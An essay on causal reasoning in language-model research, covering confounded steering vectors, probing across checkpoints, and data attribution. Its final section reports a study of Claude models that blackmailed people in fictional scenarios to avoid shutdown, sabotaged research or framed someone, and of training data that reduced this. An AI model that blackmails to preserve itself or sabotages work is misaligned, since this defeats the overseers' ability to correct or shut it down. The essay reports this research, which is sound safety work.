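Some researchers describe a finished model as confounded by its training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) studies reasoning problems whose right answers depend on logical structure, not on the events they mention. Some events often occur together in the text used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A model may therefore rely on a familiar association, such as that between smoking and lung cancer, instead of the logic of the problem. Gui and Ji represent this association as a hidden common cause of both the events in the question and the answer to it.

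One remedy is to replace the events with random capital letters, both when fine-tuning the model (training it further on a small dataset) and when testing it. Models with about 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned this way on only 100 examples, did better than models fine-tuned in the usual way and some larger models.

This is consistent with the argument from frozen weights. The association between smoking and cancer causes the model's answer, even though it is a spurious guide to the right one. If a researcher replaces "smoking" with "Q" and the answer changes, the wording caused the change. Training has turned a correlation in the text into a causal path in the network, and rerunning the model with different words measures that path correctly. But usually getting the right answer on familiar events doesn't show that a model follows the logic.

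### A direction that mixes two concepts

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model refuses requests because they are harmful. The researcher collects harmful and harmless prompts, subtracts the average activation on the harmless prompts from the average on the harmful ones, and adds the resulting vector to the model's activations in new runs. But 90% of the harmful prompts are also rude, compared with 10% of the harmless ones.

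Let z be the average activation for a polite, harmless prompt. Suppose that harm adds a vector v_A to it and rudeness adds v_B. The averages are then

- harmful prompts: z + v_A + 0.9 v_B
- harmless prompts: z + 0.1 v_B

and the difference is v_A + 0.8 v_B. Suppose also that only rudeness affects refusal, so that adding v_B raises the refusal score by 2 and adding v_A does nothing. If effects add up and scale in proportion, steering with the researcher's vector raises the score by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The researcher credits this to harm, whose real effect is zero.

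The figure of 1.6 is a correct measurement of the vector's effect, but the vector is misnamed because it also contains v_B. Using more prompts would make the estimate of the vector more precise but would not remove v_B. Randomizing which runs receive the vector would not help either, because every run that received it would get both concepts at once, just as editing a fact in a prompt also changes the wording.

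Mixing can also hide a real effect. If v_A raised the score by 1.6 and v_B lowered it by 2, the vector would leave the score unchanged, and the researcher would conclude that harm has no effect on it.

Balanced prompts solve the problem in this example. If half of each group is rude, the difference in averages is

(z + v_A + 0.5 v_B) − (z + 0.5 v_B) = v_A,

and steering with it correctly has no effect. A researcher who already has the unbalanced prompts can compare harmful with harmless ones separately among the rude prompts and among the polite ones, then average the two differences. Either method works only for features that somebody thought to balance. The harmful prompts may also be longer, or mention weapons more often. The coin toss in the school dealt with unmeasured differences between children, but no coin toss can make an existing prompt harmful while leaving everything else about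 it alone.

### When two concepts never come apart

If every harmful prompt were rude and every harmless one polite, there would be no groups to compare that differ only in harmfulness. Joshi and colleagues discuss a similar limit for sparse shift autoencoders, which learn concepts from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of ways. Under certain assumptions, the autoencoders provably recover each concept that varied, though not the concepts' order or scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the text pairs, the autoencoders recover neither sentiment nor topic.

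This limit may come from the dataset rather than the model. If all the favourable texts are about restaurants and all the unfavourable ones are about trains, a researcher with full access can easily write an angry restaurant review and run the model on it. But if that combination was rare in training, it may put the model into an unusual state.

Confounding is harder to resolve when training has tied harmfulness and rudeness together so closely that the model has only one representation for both. Suppose the activation is z + v if a prompt is harmful, rude or both, and z otherwise. If half the prompts in each group are rude, the average activation is z + v for the harmful group and z + 0.5v for the harmless group, so the difference is 0.5v. Steering with this vector may have a large effect, but the effect can't be attributed to harmfulness rather than rudeness, because the model doesn't represent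 them separately. Training a new model on data where the two often occur independently might produce separate representations, but no experiment on the original model can find them.

To tell these cases apart, a researcher can compare polite harmful prompts with rude harmless ones. If their activations differ in a way that affects later layers, the model distinguishes them. Finding no difference in one layer is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the distinction may exist in another layer.

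### Deleting race but leaving the name

Associations from training can also make a deletion fail. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' explanations mention the facts that influence their answers. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and preferred the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When only the candidates' genders were swapped, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations mentioned gender.

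Swapping a candidate's race for another gives the model a new value to use, but deleting it may leave the original race available. If certain names and races often went together in the training data, the model can still infer the race from the candidate's name. The deletion may then change the answer very little, even if race strongly affects it. Matton and colleagues describe this as a limitation of their method and did not measure how often it happens.

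They suspect that something similar happened with a medical question about a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Deleting the statement that she was anorexic barely changed three models' answers. But the question still said that she refused meals and insisted she was overweight, so the models could probably infer the diagnosis.

If the stated race is deleted from a prompt, a model may still infer race from the name, much as a backup component can take over when another is removed. Matton and colleagues plan to change correlated concepts together, as researchers do to find backup components. For now, they consider replacing a concept safer than deleting it, because a model given a different stated race may rely on that instead of guessing from the name. The replacement can still pair a name with a race that the model rarely saw together in training, and changing both may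 alter what the model infers about age or class.

None of this biases the measured effect of deleting the word. But someone checking for discrimination would want to know the effect of withholding all information about race from the model, which is a different effect.

### Comparing released models

Identifying a mechanism correctly does not explain how it arose. Patching can show that an attention head copies names to the output, but the trained weights contain no record of which documents made it do so.

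The cheapest way to study the effects of training data is to compare models that other people have already trained. Suppose models trained on more computer code are better at keeping track of objects in a story. They may also be larger, newer and trained for longer, and any of these could explain the difference. Training is an ordinary confounder here because the weights differ between models, so the argument from frozen weights no longer applies.

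Retraining can remove this confounding. For example, a researcher can train two models, one with code in its data and one without, and compare them. The researcher must then decide what replaces the code. If nothing does, the second model trains on less data, and if more news articles do, the comparison measures the effect of code relative to news. Researchers who ablate an attention head must similarly choose what replaces its output.

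### When information becomes readable

Checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training, allow comparisons within a single training run. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) used them to study when a variable becomes readable from a model's activations and when it starts to affect the answer. The study covered six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

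At each checkpoint, Xun trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a variable from activations. The probe gave a direction that distinguished the variable's values. Xun then added a vector of length 1 along that direction to the activations and measured how far the right answer's logit moved relative to that of its closest rival. Xun used random directions as a baseline.

The probes were nearly perfect from step 1,000 in every model, with an AUROC of at least 0.990. Steering along the same directions did almost nothing: in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, its effect was within the range expected from random directions. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the model away from the right answer. It helped only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect had gone by step 16,000. About two of the 48 would be expected to fall outside the range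 by chance.

Meanwhile, the signal along the direction grew. In the largest model, its typical size rose 57-fold, from 0.038 to 2.16. The variable became more prominent in the activations, but this direction did not become a better way to control the answer.

This is good evidence that a direction can be excellent for reading a variable but useless for changing the output. The models may still have used the variable along other directions or at other layers. The edit's size relative to the typical signal also changed during training, which complicates comparisons over time. In the largest model, a vector of length 1 was about 26 times the typical signal at step 1,000 but less than half of it at the end, so some of the early harm may have come from pushing the model into an unnatural state.

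The evidence is weaker for the order in the paper's subtitle, that representations "become readable before they become causal". In most cases the direction never became causal. Xun reports that readability came first in all 11 cases with a particular pattern of development, but the study tracked 192 cases and defined those 11 by the order of their milestones. The results for its two main hypotheses, about how the timing depends on model size and training step, were both indeterminate. A smaller test on another model family, OLMo-2, gave weaker results in the same direction.

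Studies of this kind also depend on correctly labelled checkpoints. Before analysing the 2.8-billion-parameter model, Xun found that a public copy had identical weights under different checkpoint labels, which would have made part of its training history meaningless.

### Did the model learn it, or did the probe?

The earliest checkpoint in Xun's study was taken after 1,000 training steps, so the study doesn't show how much of the readability came from training. Even a random network can preserve enough of a prompt for a probe to learn the rest. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) introduced a way to separate what a model learned from what the probe learned.

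In one study, researchers trained a language model with 350 million parameters on a million short programs that move a robot around an 8 × 8 grid. Each training example contained the starting grid, the final grid and the program, but none of the grids in between. They then trained probes to read facts about these hidden grids, such as the robot's position, from the model's activations.

The rules of the robot's world shape the text that trains the language model, the labels that train the probe, and the labels that test it. All three can affect the probe's accuracy, but only the first concerns what the model learned. The obvious way to isolate its effect is to train another language model on text from a world with different rules, where "turn right" might turn the robot left, and then train and test a probe on that model using labels from the original rules. If accuracy falls, the original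 model's training must have contributed to the original probe's accuracy.

Training a second language model is expensive, so Jin and Rinard found conditions under which it is unnecessary. Write acc(M, N) for the accuracy when the language model trained on rules M and the probe trained and tested on rules N. The quantity of interest is

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M),

where M′ stands for the altered rules. The second term requires a new language model. But suppose the altered rules are at least as easy to probe from the original model as the original rules would be from the altered one, so that acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M). Then

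acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M) ≥ acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′).

Computing the right side requires only the original model and a second probe. If it is positive, the left side must be positive too. A further condition gives the same guarantee with the two sets of rules swapped. Jin and Rinard argue that both conditions hold here because their altered rules only reassign three actions, so neither set of rules should be harder to learn than the other.

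Some hidden grids came after a number of steps at which the model had seen final grids in training, and others came after a new number of steps. For the most complex probe, the correction showed that raw accuracy had ranked these two groups in the wrong order. Raw accuracy was about 51% on the familiar step counts and 58% on the new ones, but the part that could be attributed to the model's training was about 15 percentage points on the familiar ones and 7 on the new ones.

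The corrected score depends on which rules are altered. When the only change was to swap left and right, the score stayed around zero, probably because the robot's path was often a mirror image of the original. Jin and Rinard therefore treat a positive score as evidence of learning but don't treat a zero as evidence against it. The method also requires knowing how the text would have looked under other rules, which is easy for a toy robot but hard for English if, for example, "dog" were an adverb. It tests only what information the activations contain, not whether the model uses it.

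### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Data attribution methods try to identify the training examples behind a behaviour by scoring each example's estimated influence on an output. The direct check is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes. Checking every example in a dataset of 5,000 this way takes 5,000 training runs. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *DATE-LM* that even a standard approximation takes hundreds of runs, which is impractical for larger language models.

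Removing one example at a time can also miss redundant causes. If 20 documents state the same fact, the model may still learn it when any one of them is removed. Jiao and colleagues therefore removed groups of high-scoring examples. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on 5,473 facts after consistently altering some of them, for instance by replacing Italy with Canada. The models learned to make the same substitution on new questions. For each altered answer, Jiao and colleagues removed the ten examples that a method ranked highest, retrained the model, and counted how often the false answers remained.

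| Method used to choose the examples | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| Similarity of activations | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
| Similarity of gradients | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| LESS, another gradient method | 12.4% | 14.8% | 23.0% |

(A gradient describes how an example would push the weights during training.)

Comparing gradients worked very well for the largest model, but no method was best on every task in the benchmark. The figures are more useful for comparing methods than for judging how much removal achieved, because the test used only questions that the original model had answered falsely every time, and retraining on the same data might have changed some of those answers. Removing ten random examples would have given a useful baseline.

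Another experiment shows why retraining matters. Jiao and colleagues asked each method to find the training examples that supported a set of true facts. For the 8-billion-parameter model, keyword search placed 87% of these examples among its top 50 results, while LESS placed 4%. But when they removed each method's top ten results and retrained the model, removing LESS's results lowered accuracy more. The model answered correctly 29% of the time, compared with 39% after removing the keyword search results. The examples that most clearly state a fact are not always the ones that most affect whether the model repeats it.

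The same thing happened with unsafe training examples. On the largest model, activation similarity identified them almost perfectly when the rest of the data contained no safety training, and LESS did much worse. Yet removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest produced a safer model on all three tests. Jiao and colleagues averaged these results over five runs of each retrained model, which reduces noise in the replies but doesn't show how much the results would vary if they trained the model again.

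### One training run is one sample

Training involves chance. The weights usually start at random values, and the examples arrive in a random order. A claim that some data produces a mechanism is therefore a claim about many possible training runs. If S stands for all the random choices, D₁ and D₀ for two datasets, and m for a measurement of the finished model, the average effect of the data is

E[m(D₁, S)] − E[m(D₀, S)].

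Comparing one model trained on dataset D₀ with one trained on D₁ can confuse the effect of the data with random variation between training runs. Suppose a certain kind of attention head forms in half of all runs, whatever the data. A researcher who trains one model on each dataset has a one in four chance of finding the head only in the D₁ model, and might wrongly credit the data. With five models on each dataset, the chance of finding it in every D₁ model and no D₀ model is 1 in 1,024. Testing the original two models on a million more prompts would describe those models more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the data caused the difference.

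Models trained from different random starting points can differ internally even when they behave almost identically. GPT-2 small, for example, needed three heads to carry the answer to indirect object prompts, while five models trained from other starting points needed only two. Anyone who had studied only GPT-2 small might have looked in its training data for an explanation of the third head, though the difference may be due to chance alone.

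The same caution applies to small improvements from choosing better training data. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on each of three random selections of examples, and it scored 60.9%, 59.4% and 60.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Five deliberate selection methods gave scores from 58.4% to 62.4%, and two of them fell within the range of the random selections.

Researchers can test a causal claim about one trained model without sampling multiple training runs. If patching shows that GPT-2 small relies on a particular head for certain prompts, that finding holds for GPT-2 small even if other models lack the head.

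### Changing what Claude learned from

Researchers at Anthropic have intervened on models by changing their training data. In 2025, the company reported that Claude and other developers' models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional scenarios, for example to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues trained versions of older Claude models on different data to see what would reduce this behaviour. Their main measure for Claude Sonnet 4 was its average rate of misconduct across scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

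| Additional training data | Amount (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude declines to misbehave in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Claude declines and discusses its ethical reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Claude advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows. Claude behaved well in both datasets, so the good behaviour alone can't explain the difference. To produce the better replies, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude extra instructions about its values, then removed them before training. The results were similar when every dataset had exactly 8,000 conversations, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference either. They conclude that teaching a model why an action is right helps.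 That is plausible, but the instructions may also have changed the replies' tone or thoroughness, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the ethical reasoning.

The advice data is more surprising because it looks so different from the test, with a user facing the dilemma and Claude only giving advice. In the final step of producing this data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%. Skipping an earlier step, which improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error. These comparisons show that the rewriting mattered, but not which part of it.

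In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. They are unsure whether the stories needed to show good psychological health, as many did, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked. To see whether such gains last, they trained four versions of a smaller model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies. The versions that had started with the constitution documents stayed ahead.

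Training on scenarios close to the test lowered the misconduct rate without improving behaviour on separate audits, so the test became a worse guide to behaviour in general. Kutasov and colleagues also point out that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Released models differ in many ways, so the experiments on versions of Sonnet 4 are stronger evidence than this comparison. In those experiments too, the advice data gave the best overall result on a broader audit.

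These experiments establish that certain data reduces misconduct, but not that the original models misbehaved because they lacked that data. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the misconduct: that training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded it, that training on other skills had encouraged it, or that safety training had left a gap, so Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories.

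They favour the third explanation. The best evidence for it is that stories about good AIs helped, and that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. They also argue against the first two explanations by pointing out that behaviour improved during reinforcement learning, even in the version with no special preparation. But that stage used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the improvement is weak evidence about whether training on other skills had caused the problem. A direct test would be to retrain the model without the tasks that taught those other skills, several times if possible, and check whether the blackmail disappeared.
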